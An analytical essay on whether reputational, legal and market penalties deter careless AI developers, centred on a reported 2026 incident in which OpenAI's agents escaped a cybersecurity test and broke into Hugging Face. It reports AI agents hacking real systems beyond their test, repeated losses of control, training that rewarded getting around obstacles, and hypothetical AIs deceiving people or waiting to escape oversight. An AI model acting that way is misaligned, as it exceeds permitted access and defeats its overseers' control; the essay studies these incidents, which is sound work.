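OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, yet people still disagreed about what it had done wrong. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to talk of AI "going rogue" because people at OpenAI had chosen to switch off certain safeguards for the test. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) also reports the view of Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, who stressed how much the models had done without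 human direction. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. All three could be right, because a firm can mean no harm, have a sound reason for removing safeguards during a test, and still be careless about containing what it is testing.

Deterrence does not require proof of carelessness. Some laws make a company pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, which gives it a reason to prevent the harm. But customers are trying to predict what the company will do next rather than enforce a rule, so they learn a lot from an incident only if careful companies rarely have one.

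At the near-miss rates used earlier, 30% a year for a careless developer and 3% for a careful one, an observer who starts at even odds should be 91% confident after a single incident that the developer is careless. If the careful developer's rate were 20%, the observer should be only 60% confident. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta both disclosed within weeks of the break-in that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. Those disclosures made it easier to see the break-in as an industry-wide problem, though the scale of the attack on Hugging Face still set OpenAI apart.

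Evidence about a firm's particular decisions can help show whether it was careless, which a count of incidents can't. On June 27, almost two weeks before the intrusion began, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its research systems. Staff traced it to agents in the same kind of cybersecurity test, which were using an improvised message board, and decided they did not need to stop the run. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles in ways it had not intended. The staff's decision and the training problem could each support a charge of carelessness. A fair judge would also want to know how many similar alerts the staff dealt with each week and how many turned out to be harmless.

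Almost all of this evidence comes from OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's technical report omits the instructions its researchers gave the agents, which would help to show what the company had asked for. The outside researchers could not fill this gap. They could study the agents' actions in great detail, but had much less freedom to study the people who had allowed those actions. OpenAI set the scope of their review, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the company's own investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although the researchers say they noted any removals that were important to their conclusions.

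## Does the penalty arrive while the firm can still feel it?

OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in at Hugging Face twelve days after it began, presumably while the people who had set up the test were still in their jobs. The penalty for other kinds of misconduct takes years to arrive, and by then the managers responsible may have left. A large enough catastrophe would be even harder to deter through reputation, since it could destroy both the firm and the customers who would have punished it.

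### What a long delay does to a penalty

In American cases of accounting fraud, a median of 26 months passed between the start of the violation and its exposure, and a median of 41 more before enforcement ended. Investors react as soon as they hear the first bad news, so for fraud against investors, the reputational penalty tends to arrive before the legal one. Karpoff, Koester and colleagues (2014), in *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research*, traced the history of 1,099 cases and found that four databases popular with researchers date the misconduct, on average, between 150 and 1,017 days after it first became public. Studies that rely on those dates miss more than half of the first day's fall in the share price.

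Pollution can take far longer to cost a company anything. DuPont used PFOA, a toxic substance that does not break down in the environment, to make Teflon. In 1984 its executives learned that PFOA had entered the water supplies of nearby communities. They could have stopped using it or paid to reduce the emissions, but they carried on and doubled production. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used internal documents to work out what each choice was worth to the company at the time.

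DuPont did not start paying significant penalties until 2017. Discounted over 33 years, a $1 billion penalty in 2017 was worth about $100 million in 1984. Shapira and Zingales calculate that polluting without any controls was profitable if the executives put the chance of being caught and punished below 19%. If the same penalty had been due at once, its present value would have been ten times as large and the threshold roughly 2%. Ignorance is a poor explanation for the decision, since company insiders were already calling PFOA their "number one legal issue".

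For both kinds of misconduct, the table uses the discount rate implied by those figures, about 7% a year. It also uses an assumed 15% chance that a manager leaves the firm in any given year.

| Penalty | Delay after the decision | Worth of each dollar at the time of the decision | Chance that the manager is still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure of accounting fraud | 26 months | 86 cents | 70% |
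| End of enforcement for accounting fraud | about 67 months | 68 cents | 40% |
| DuPont's first large payments | 33 years | 10 cents | under 1% |

By the time news about PFOA emerged, everyone relevant at DuPont from the 1980s had died, retired or escaped mention in the press. The company had also helped lengthen the delay. It knew far more about PFOA than outsiders did, and it could limit how far damaging findings spread and how many people believed them. At a 7% discount rate, each extra year of doubt reduced the present value of the eventual penalty by about 7%.

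This is one extreme case, so it cannot show how often delayed penalties fail to deter. But Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because a respected company with a long history seemed unlikely to behave this way. DuPont is also the kind of firm for which Polinsky and Shavell expected reputation to work best.

Competition shortens a firm's horizon further. A $1 penalty due in ten years, discounted at 7%, is equivalent to about 50 cents today. If the firm also sees a 30% chance each year that rivals will drive it out of business, the same penalty is equivalent to less than 2 cents, because the firm probably won't be around to pay it. Meanwhile, skipping a month of safety tests puts a product on sale a month earlier. Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had also worked at OpenAI, believes both companies care more about beating each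 other and their foreign competitors than about safety.

### When nobody is left to pay

A firm is judgment-proof if the harm it causes exceeds everything it owns. In Shavell (1986), *The Judgment Proof Problem*, a person with $30,000 treats a potential accident liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million of assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, and spend too little on running it safely.

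Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident once it has spent that much, and H the harm an accident would do. Society is best off if the firm chooses x to make this sum as small as possible:

x + p(x) × H

A firm whose assets A are smaller than H has a different sum to minimise, assuming it cares only about its average return:

x + p(x) × A

Suppose a precaution lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It is worth $10 billion to society. A developer worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, so it would pay at most $500 million to protect itself, even if the disaster were ten times as large. Reputation cannot raise this limit, because it is already part of what the firm is worth. Losses from lawsuits and departing customers also come out of the same $500 billion.

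A firm's size helps, but not enough. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) put Anthropic's market value at about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026 and closer to $1 trillion nine days later. At those values, the same precaution would be worth between $1 billion and $1.8 billion to its shareholders.

Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it failed to take proper care. Suppose a $2 billion precaution cuts the chance of the $10 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.9%. If the $500 billion developer would be liable even after taking the precaution, taking it saves an expected $0.5 billion, so the developer refuses. If the precaution frees it from liability altogether, it saves an expected $5 billion, so the developer takes it. Customers could create the same incentive by forgiving careful firms completely,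 much as investors forgave airlines for crashes that were not their fault. But customers would need to know afterwards which precautions the firm had taken, and enough of the economy would have to survive for their forgiveness to be worth something.

People who fear ruin may also take more care than these calculations suggest. *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion* (Friehe, 2007) showed that some people who could not pay for the harm they might cause will spend more on precautions than others who could pay. That might describe a founder whose whole fortune is in one company, but it fits diversified shareholders less well.

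All of this assumes that the disaster ruins only the firm that caused it. A disaster that wrecked the economy, or led governments to shut down the whole industry, would leave both careful and careless developers with nothing. If no disaster happened, the careless developer would be ahead, having saved time and money. Either way, the careful developer doesn't win its rival's customers, which is the reward that reputation normally provides. And if the careful developer believes that rivals have a 30% chance of causing the disaster anyway, its precaution protects it only in the other 70% of cases, and the $0.5 billion falls to $0.35 billion.

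### Developers would suffer too

An obvious reply is that the people who run AI companies are afraid of dying in a disaster themselves. That fear doesn't depend on anyone tracing the blame, and bankruptcy law doesn't limit it.

Employees' concern for their own safety adds little to what a developer would pay for a precaution. Nolan reports that Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees. If each would give up $20,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, which is fairly cautious, together they would give up $100 million. That would raise what the $500 billion developer would pay from $0.5 billion to $0.6 billion, still far below the $10 billion that the precaution is worth to everyone. Staff who also care about their families and strangers would pay more, but they would have to care a great deal to close the gap.

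AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) makes the same argument using the example of a person deciding whether to deploy the largest AI model yet. They think there is a 1% chance that it will turn out to be an existential threat. They value humanity's future highly, but cancelling the project would badly damage their career and, in expectation, save only 1% of that future. If they also expect somebody else to deploy a similar model soon, cancelling achieves even less.

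Fear does change some decisions, such as Coxon's decision to leave. An employer that loses researchers this way is penalized for the risk before any disaster happens. But leaving hardly makes the researcher safer, and fear can also lead people to build more AI. According to Nolan, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and they then started a competitor.

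### Could investors charge for the risk today?

A share price can bring a future loss into the present. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year indefinitely and investors want a 10% return. If h is the yearly chance of a disaster that destroys the company, then in billions of dollars it is worth

50 / (0.10 + h)

The company is worth about $495 billion if h is 0.1% and about $455 billion if h is 1%. Fully informed investors would therefore mark a careless developer down by 8% straight away, and managers paid in shares would notice. But investors can't yet tell from a clean record or published tests whether h is 1% or 0.1%. They would also count only the loss of the company. And if a disaster at either developer would destroy both, each faces a combined risk of 1.1%, and both are worth the same, about $450 billion.

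Some evidence suggests that investors anticipate AI harms. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) studied American share prices around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, using ratings of how well companies managed environmental, social and governance (ESG) risks. Over about two weeks, shares in the worst-rated fifth of companies lost 2.9% relative to their expected path, while shares in the best-rated fifth gained about 1%. The gap was wider among companies more exposed to AI, and ratings for privacy and data security mattered most. Option prices showed that investors had become more worried about sudden large losses at the badly rated companies. Analysts had not changed their profit forecasts, which suggests that investors were demanding a higher return for the extra risk.

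Investors could do this because someone had already published ratings that distinguished the companies. The study excludes technology companies, so it covers businesses that use AI but not the developers. The harms were data breaches and discrimination lawsuits, which a company survives. Among companies exposed to AI, a strategy of buying the badly rated ones and betting against the well rated ones earned about 55% over the next two years. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret this return as the reward for bearing the risk, but it would also have occurred if investors had overreacted. Either way, higher returns to investors don't show that any company became more careful.

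An initial public offering should be a good time for investors to charge for risk, since they are setting a price and the company must disclose its risks. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing of October 2026. These included the risks that its models might develop faster than its safety measures and that a serious incident at any leading developer could hurt Anthropic too. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the filing had little on the risks to people other than investors.

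Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings in its prospectus. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion from 980 million shares at $83 each, and that the shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, up 17%. The price might have been higher without the warnings. Nobody can observe that price, but long, general warnings would not have helped investors much in judging whether Anthropic was more dangerous than its rivals.

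### Could insurers?

An insurer that charged careless developers more would make them pay every year for a disaster that might never come. But Shavell showed why a firm has little reason to buy such a policy if it couldn't pay the full damages itself. When someone with $30,000 buys $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium pays for losses they would never have had to bear. For the $500 billion developer facing a 0.1% yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster, a fair premium would be $10 billion a year, of which $9.5 billion would cover other people's losses that the developer couldn't pay for.

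The law could make insurance compulsory, or require firms to hold enough assets to pay for the harm they might do. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2004) found that such rules can improve firms' decisions but may also shut out some firms that ought to be allowed to operate. Insurance may not be available for the largest risks. American law caps nuclear operators' liability at the most insurance their industry can obtain. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out that this cap does not limit the damage an accident could do.

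Insurance makes a firm safer only if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. Otherwise, the firm pays the same premium whatever it does and has less to fear from an accident than it would without insurance. In Shavell's example, an insurer can easily check whether a nuclear plant has installed a safety device but not how well it trains its operators. Similarly, an AI insurer could have confirmed that OpenAI had a monitoring tool, but it would have struggled to predict that staff would see an alert on June 27 and let the test continue.

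Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judged nuclear operators on how well they managed risk, not just on whether they obeyed the rules. Operators with good records of their safety management could get insurance and loans more easily. This is encouraging, but nuclear engineers know a lot about how reactors fail, while insurers of AI would be estimating the chance of something that has never happened, in systems that change every few months.

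### Damages for the disaster that did not happen

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed making developers pay for catastrophic risk while they still can. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and, when it struggles to find volunteers, manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. But the case also reveals that the developer released a system willing to deceive and coerce people, and that such a system might have done far worse. Weil would have the court add punitive damages for that larger risk, even if the developer had followed the industry's best practices.

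The arithmetic depends on how often such warning shots occur. If there are k of them for every catastrophe, and a catastrophe does harm H, then the extra damages in each case should be

H / k

With 1,000 warning shots per $10 trillion catastrophe, damages would be $10 billion a case, which a large developer could pay. With only 10, they would be $1 trillion a case, and the $500 billion developer would be judgment-proof again. Weil accepts this limit and says that if warning shots turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve models before release, as they do with drugs.

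Weil's ratio should count only the cases that reach a court. If outsiders discover and trace one warning shot in ten, the damages in each case have to rise from $10 billion to $100 billion. The warning shot also has to come from the same fault as the catastrophe. Weil notes that a more capable system might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control, so there would be no earlier lawsuit. A developer could also reduce its damages by training away small, clumsy deceptions without reducing that danger.

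Courts would also have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that did not happen, and Weil thinks researchers need to develop better methods for this. A judge who overestimated the risk tenfold could bankrupt a careful company. But judges, unlike customers and investors, can order a company to hand over its records. Weil's plan is still a proposal, so there are no court decisions to judge it by.

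### Punishing conduct before any harm

Critics can punish a company for what it publishes, promises or refuses to do, even before anyone is injured. The penalty then follows within days or months.

Safety grades are one way to impose a reputational penalty while it can still affect the firm. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. In a statement to Axios, Mistral objected that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download, since their customers choose the safety controls.

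Grades are quick to produce because they need only public information, but this also limits what they can measure. OpenAI got the top grade for risk assessment because of its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered the results on July 7. Two days later, OpenAI's agents began the intrusion at Hugging Face. A customer who relied on the grade would have had no warning, though the grade was not necessarily wrong, since a company can have the best tests in the industry and still contain them badly.

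Meta may have improved because of the grades or for other reasons, such as new laws. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the previous edition, found that even the best performers lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight. In other areas, companies moved the wrong way while the institute was grading them. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models. If poor grades drove away any customers, the military contracts were presumably worth more.

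*The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, attacked Anthropic more directly on November 18, 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the organisers' charges that Anthropic warned about AI systems that build better AI systems while presenting this to investors as an advantage, dropped its commitments to pause on its own, and lobbied to weaken safety bills. The signatories included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, and people who want AI development to go faster.

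In Klein and Leffler's terms, Anthropic's reputation for safety is collateral. The signatories were trying to make the company forfeit it over conduct that anyone could check, without waiting for a disaster. The 17% rise the next day suggests that investors were not persuaded.

Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that the company was moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work. Amodei proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, and said Anthropic would try a 14-day wait. That partly addresses the critics' main complaint.

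The timing is weak evidence that the statement caused the delay. Amodei called the delay proactive. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, notes that Amodei had already urged the industry to slow down in September, and Anthropic had been moving staff to safety work for months. Coxon's resignation, the protests outside Anthropic's offices and the summer's break-ins may all have contributed. Criticism probably had some influence on what Anthropic announced, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

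Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement of a six-week delay. One morning's trading proves little, especially as rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking had spread over the weekend. But investors did not treat the delay as a disaster, so a developer may have less to lose from slowing down than its managers fear.

This kind of pressure works best on a company that has asked people to trust it on safety. The statement acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race but singles out Anthropic because it presents itself as a safety company. A developer that had made no safety promises would have been much harder to embarrass, and other developers that saw the episode might decide to promise less.

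## Do smaller incidents make developers pay for the larger risk?

A developer that makes few promises about safety gives critics little to hold against it, but it can still have an accident. Some people who worry about catastrophic AI risk hope for a warning shot, an incident that reveals a larger danger without being a catastrophe itself. A developer loses no customers today over a disaster that might happen in ten years, but it might lose some over a break-in that newspapers report this week with its name in the headline. If customers and governments treat the small incident as evidence about the large one, the distant risk starts to hurt the developer now.

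The careless developer described earlier has a 30% chance of a near miss each year, and the careful one has a 3% chance. If each near miss costs $1 billion in lost business, being careful saves an average of $270 million a year, enough to pay for a $50 million precaution five times over. Suppose instead that outsiders hear about only half of the near misses, trace 80% of those to the right firm, and treat 30% of the traced ones as a sign of serious danger. Being careful then saves only about $32 million a year, so the developer skips the precaution. The first two fractions measure visibility and attribution, and the third depends on how people interpret an incident that did little harm.

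### A warning or a fixed bug?

Writers on AI governance have suggested that a warning shot must meet several conditions to change anything. It has to surprise people, because people don't revise their beliefs over something they expected. People have to think AI caused it. It has to turn them against risky AI development instead of making them want more AI, and somebody needs to have a workable response ready.

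Plausible incidents often fail at least one of these. If a terrorist used AI to start a pandemic, scientists might never establish that AI was involved, and governments would probably want more AI to help develop vaccines. An attack on a power grid would be easier to connect with AI, but people might blame the foreign power behind it and buy AI defences. Disruption to daily life seems to matter more than technical sophistication. In 2015 hackers cut the electricity of about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, never reached the pipeline's controls, but it caused petrol shortages and prompted a White House response.

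A more basic objection is that whether an incident was a "warning shot" is a matter of interpretation. An incident that looks like a narrow escape to someone who already fears AI looks to others like a bug that engineers found and fixed, and they may even count it as proof that the safeguards work. Since nothing terrible happened, neither side can use the incident to refute the other.

The sceptic is partly right. The yearly risk of a catastrophe is roughly the chance that an AI system does something dangerous, multiplied by the chance that it is not contained. Suppose an observer puts the chance of dangerous behaviour at 1% and the chance that containment fails at 50%, for a risk of 0.5%. Then an AI system breaks into a company, which stops it within days. The observer might reasonably raise the first estimate to 30% and lower the second to 10%. Containment now seems a fifth as likely to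 fail, but the overall risk has risen sixfold, to 3%. Someone who noticed only that the defences had held would think the risk had fallen.

### Why a lucky escape can be reassuring

Experiments suggest that near misses make many people more willing to take a risk. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) told participants controlling a Mars rover that a severe dust storm was forecast. They could drive on and risk wrecking the rover, or stop and lose time. Participants who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged were more likely to drive on, although everyone had the same information about how dangerous a storm was. If each storm has a 40% chance of wrecking the rover, the chance is still 40% after it has survived three. The participants seem to have understood the odds but felt safer anyway.

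People are also lenient towards managers who get lucky. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, 2011) describes an experiment in which business students, NASA staff and space contractors judged a fictional manager who had skipped checks before launching a spacecraft. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions of the story. In the first, the mission succeeded. In the second, a design flaw caused trouble, but the position of the sun happened to save the mission. In the third, the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both above the manager who lost the spacecraft. A board or group of investors that reasons this way will not penalise a chief executive for a near miss.

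The description of the event can reverse the effect. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, gave people scenarios about hurricanes threatening their home, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season, and deepwater oil drilling. People took fewer precautions when a past escape looked like a disaster that had not happened, because earlier storms had done no damage. They took more when it looked like a disaster that had almost happened, for example because a tree had crushed a neighbour's empty car.

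These participants made decisions about imaginary hazards, and most had no money at stake. Hurricanes are also familiar, so people can learn little about their frequency from one more storm, though they should learn a lot from the first near miss of a new kind. But airlines, which have strong reasons to learn, show a similar pattern. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, examined American carriers from 1990 to 2007. The airlines became safer after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear sign of serious danger.

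A developer can therefore gain a good deal from a favorable description of its incident. After the break-in at Hugging Face, one could truthfully say that Hugging Face had stopped the intruder within two days and found no sign of changes to its public models, or that the agents had gained the power to alter its private source code. To its credit, OpenAI called the break-in a warning shot for the company and for the world. Inside OpenAI, the surprise may already have worn off. Blumenthal cites an employee who told *Time* that the incident felt like a big warning shot from outside, but that related ones had been happening internally for some time.

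### Events that move governments

Political scientists have studied the same problem for ordinary disasters. Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) calls an event "focusing" if it is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or suggests greater harm to come, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. That timing gives outsiders a chance to set the agenda, because officials have no head start in shaping how the public sees the problem.

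Whether they use the chance depends on how well organised they are. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. After an earthquake, an established network of scientists and engineers pressed Congress for research and safer buildings. No comparable network existed for hurricanes, and Congress talked mainly about relief for the victims. An event can also break a deadlock. Congress had argued over a liability law for oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later.

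International agreements seem to need even more preparation. Within five months of the Chernobyl nuclear disaster in April 1986, governments had produced two treaties, one on warning other countries of accidents and one on helping them afterwards. Fallout had crossed borders, and its source was beyond dispute. The International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, had experts trusted by both sides in the Cold War, and could draft a treaty quickly. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same top severity rating but led only to a non-binding action plan. Governments agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, but by then a United Nations body had spent years preparing for an agreement and industry was developing substitutes. These few famous cases suggest, but can't prove, that AI would need a worse shock to get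 the same result because it has no equivalent of the atomic agency.

Even when an event leads to a law, the law applies to every company in the industry. A developer has less to fear from an accident if it expects new rules for itself and its rivals than if it expects to lose customers to those rivals.

### Who paid for Three Mile Island?

On March 28, 1979, a stuck valve and a series of operator mistakes caused part of a reactor core to melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The containment building held, very little radiation escaped, and nobody died in the accident. Many Americans still decided that they had just escaped a catastrophe, though by the standards of Tinsley and colleagues they could easily have seen the accident as a disaster that didn't happen. Around 140,000 people had left the area, officials had contradicted one another in public, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about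 a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days before the accident.

The owner, General Public Utilities, paid heavily. It lost one reactor, and the undamaged one next to it stayed shut until 1985. But others paid too. In 1981 Pennsylvania's governor, Dick Thornburgh, proposed that others cover more than two-thirds of the $760 million still needed for the clean-up. The company would pay $245 million, insurers $90 million, the rest of the electricity industry $190 million, the federal government $190 million, and the states of Pennsylvania and New Jersey $45 million between them.

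Other utilities also lost value. Hill and Schneeweis (1983), in *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Electric Utility Stock Prices*, found that the shares of companies with nuclear plants fell more than those of companies without them. Investors presumably expected tighter rules across the industry, as they may have after the BP spill. Utilities cancelled dozens of planned reactors over the next few years, and American regulators did not approve construction of a new one until 2012. The accident was only partly to blame. Costs had been rising and growth in electricity demand had been slowing since the mid-1970s, and utilities had been cancelling reactors well before 1979.

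*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how the utilities responded. Their executives concluded that another serious accident at any plant could destroy the whole industry, so each had a stake in how the worst plant was run. Within nine months they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every utility with a nuclear plant joined. INPO sends teams of engineers, many borrowed from other utilities, to inspect and grade each plant. The chief executives then meet and hear how their plants compare. INPO does not publish the grades, so the pressure on a badly rated executive comes from the fear of losing other executives' respect.

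This peer pressure worked partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government regulator, could close plants. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the plant's owner to fix the problems. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's directors a scathing letter, and the top executives soon left.

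Most of the utilities were also regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, so a utility could let a neighbour's engineers inspect its plant without giving away anything valuable. An AI developer that opened its research systems to a rival's engineers would reveal its next product.

### A reputation that everyone shares

*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) explains how such an industry can remain distrusted. If outsiders see each member's record imperfectly, they judge it partly by how the group has behaved. A newcomer to a distrusted group therefore gets little credit for honesty and has little reason to be honest, so the group keeps behaving badly and confirms the distrust. Tirole found that a single temporary shock can leave a group with a bad reputation long after the members responsible have gone. One company's scandal could thus make safety less rewarding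 for companies founded later.

In *Strategic Responses to the Reputation Commons Problem*, King, Lenox and Barnett (2002) compare a shared reputation to a common pasture, where each farmer gains by grazing another cow but all of them lose when the grass runs out. Suppose that an accident at any of five AI developers would cost each of them $20 billion, and that one developer could spend $50 million to reduce the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points. This precaution would save the industry an expected $100 million, but the developer's own share would be only $20 million, less than the precaution costs, so it leaves the precaution to others. All five would be better off with a binding agreement to pay for such precautions.

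They could do this as the nuclear utilities did, by raising everyone's standards, or a careful firm could try to show outsiders that it is different. They could also improve the industry's image without changing its conduct, and the chemical industry's record suggests that this is a real temptation. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies later launched Responsible Care, a code of good practice that at first had no outside inspections or real penalties. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that its members improved their environmental performance more slowly than companies that had not joined. Yet *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that after the programme began, an accident at one chemical company did less damage to the share prices of others. These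 results suggest that the programme protected members' reputations without making them cleaner, and so weakened a penalty that might have pushed them to improve.

The AI industry's first joint response to the Hugging Face break-in was to promote open-source AI. Within a week of OpenAI's admission, dozens of companies led by the chipmaker Nvidia formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop open-source cybersecurity tools. Many of the same companies had signed an open letter days earlier. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, interprets both as an effort to stop the US government cracking down on open-weight models. The companies had a fair argument for these models, since Hugging Face had needed one to analyse the attack. But the industry was using a break-in by one company's closed models as a reason to build more AI, much as sceptics of warning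 shots would predict. The alliance also doesn't inspect any company's testing, which is where OpenAI's trouble began.

### Bills that were already waiting

Two days after OpenAI's admission about the break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require the largest developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the announcement from Lieu's office, cites the break-in as evidence that the danger is no longer theoretical.

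The break-in did not cause the bill, however. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) dates the draft to July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Moran had also introduced a separate AI incident-reporting bill in late June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The incident drew attention to existing proposals, as one would expect from Birkland's work.

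The bill would probably not have applied to the break-in either. It covers systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, and the model that did most of the damage was not on sale. A developer that feared only this law would have had no reason to run that test more carefully.

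By the end of November, the bill was still in committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that the Senate blocked another shutdown bill, from Senator John Kennedy, the same month. Four months is a short time to judge by, since the *Exxon Valdez* law took 17 months. Lieu joins the Democratic leadership in January, his party has won both chambers, and the subject has support from both parties. But as of early December 2026, the break-in had not led Congress to impose any new duty on OpenAI.

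### What the break-in cost OpenAI

State officials put more direct pressure on OpenAI. On August 3, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman, telling the company to preserve 11 categories of records and protect whistleblowers from retaliation (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They also wanted it to stop this kind of hacking test until it could show that it could run one safely. Alabama opened an investigation later that month. On September 9, Blumenthal sent the company seven questions, including whether it had withheld anything from the outside investigators, and asked for answers within 15 days.

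California sued OpenAI on November 16. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of obstructing its investigation, and says OpenAI's own officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it sued. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, the penalties would total about $400,000. A court could count many more violations, for instance by counting each misleading statement separately. The state also wants remedies that could cost far more, including court-ordered changes to how OpenAI works and the surrender of any profits from the alleged practices, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging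 Face hack*. A court would impose all of these, so they are not reputational penalties in the strict sense, but the publicity might also damage OpenAI's reputation.

Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI over the hack. Its CEO, Clément Delangue, instead asked for $100 million worth of computing power and a complete record of what the agents had done, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither request by July 27. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its programme for cyber defenders.

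The best-documented expense is the investigation. OpenAI said in early August that it had spent 3 million GPU hours on it and examined more than 7 billion log entries. A GPU hour is one hour's work by one AI chip. In *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, Forlini (2026) consulted experts who valued the GPU time at between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the chips, with about $7 million a safe guess. Even $15 million is less than three hours of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. Forlini also notes that OpenAI may have diverted the chips from other research instead of buying more chip time, in which case it gave up research rather than extra money.

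That lost research could be the largest cost. An OpenAI engineer told a security conference that the company was slowing its research to improve security. Nobody outside OpenAI knows by how much. If the company delayed a new model by even a week, the lost sales could exceed the full cost of the investigation.

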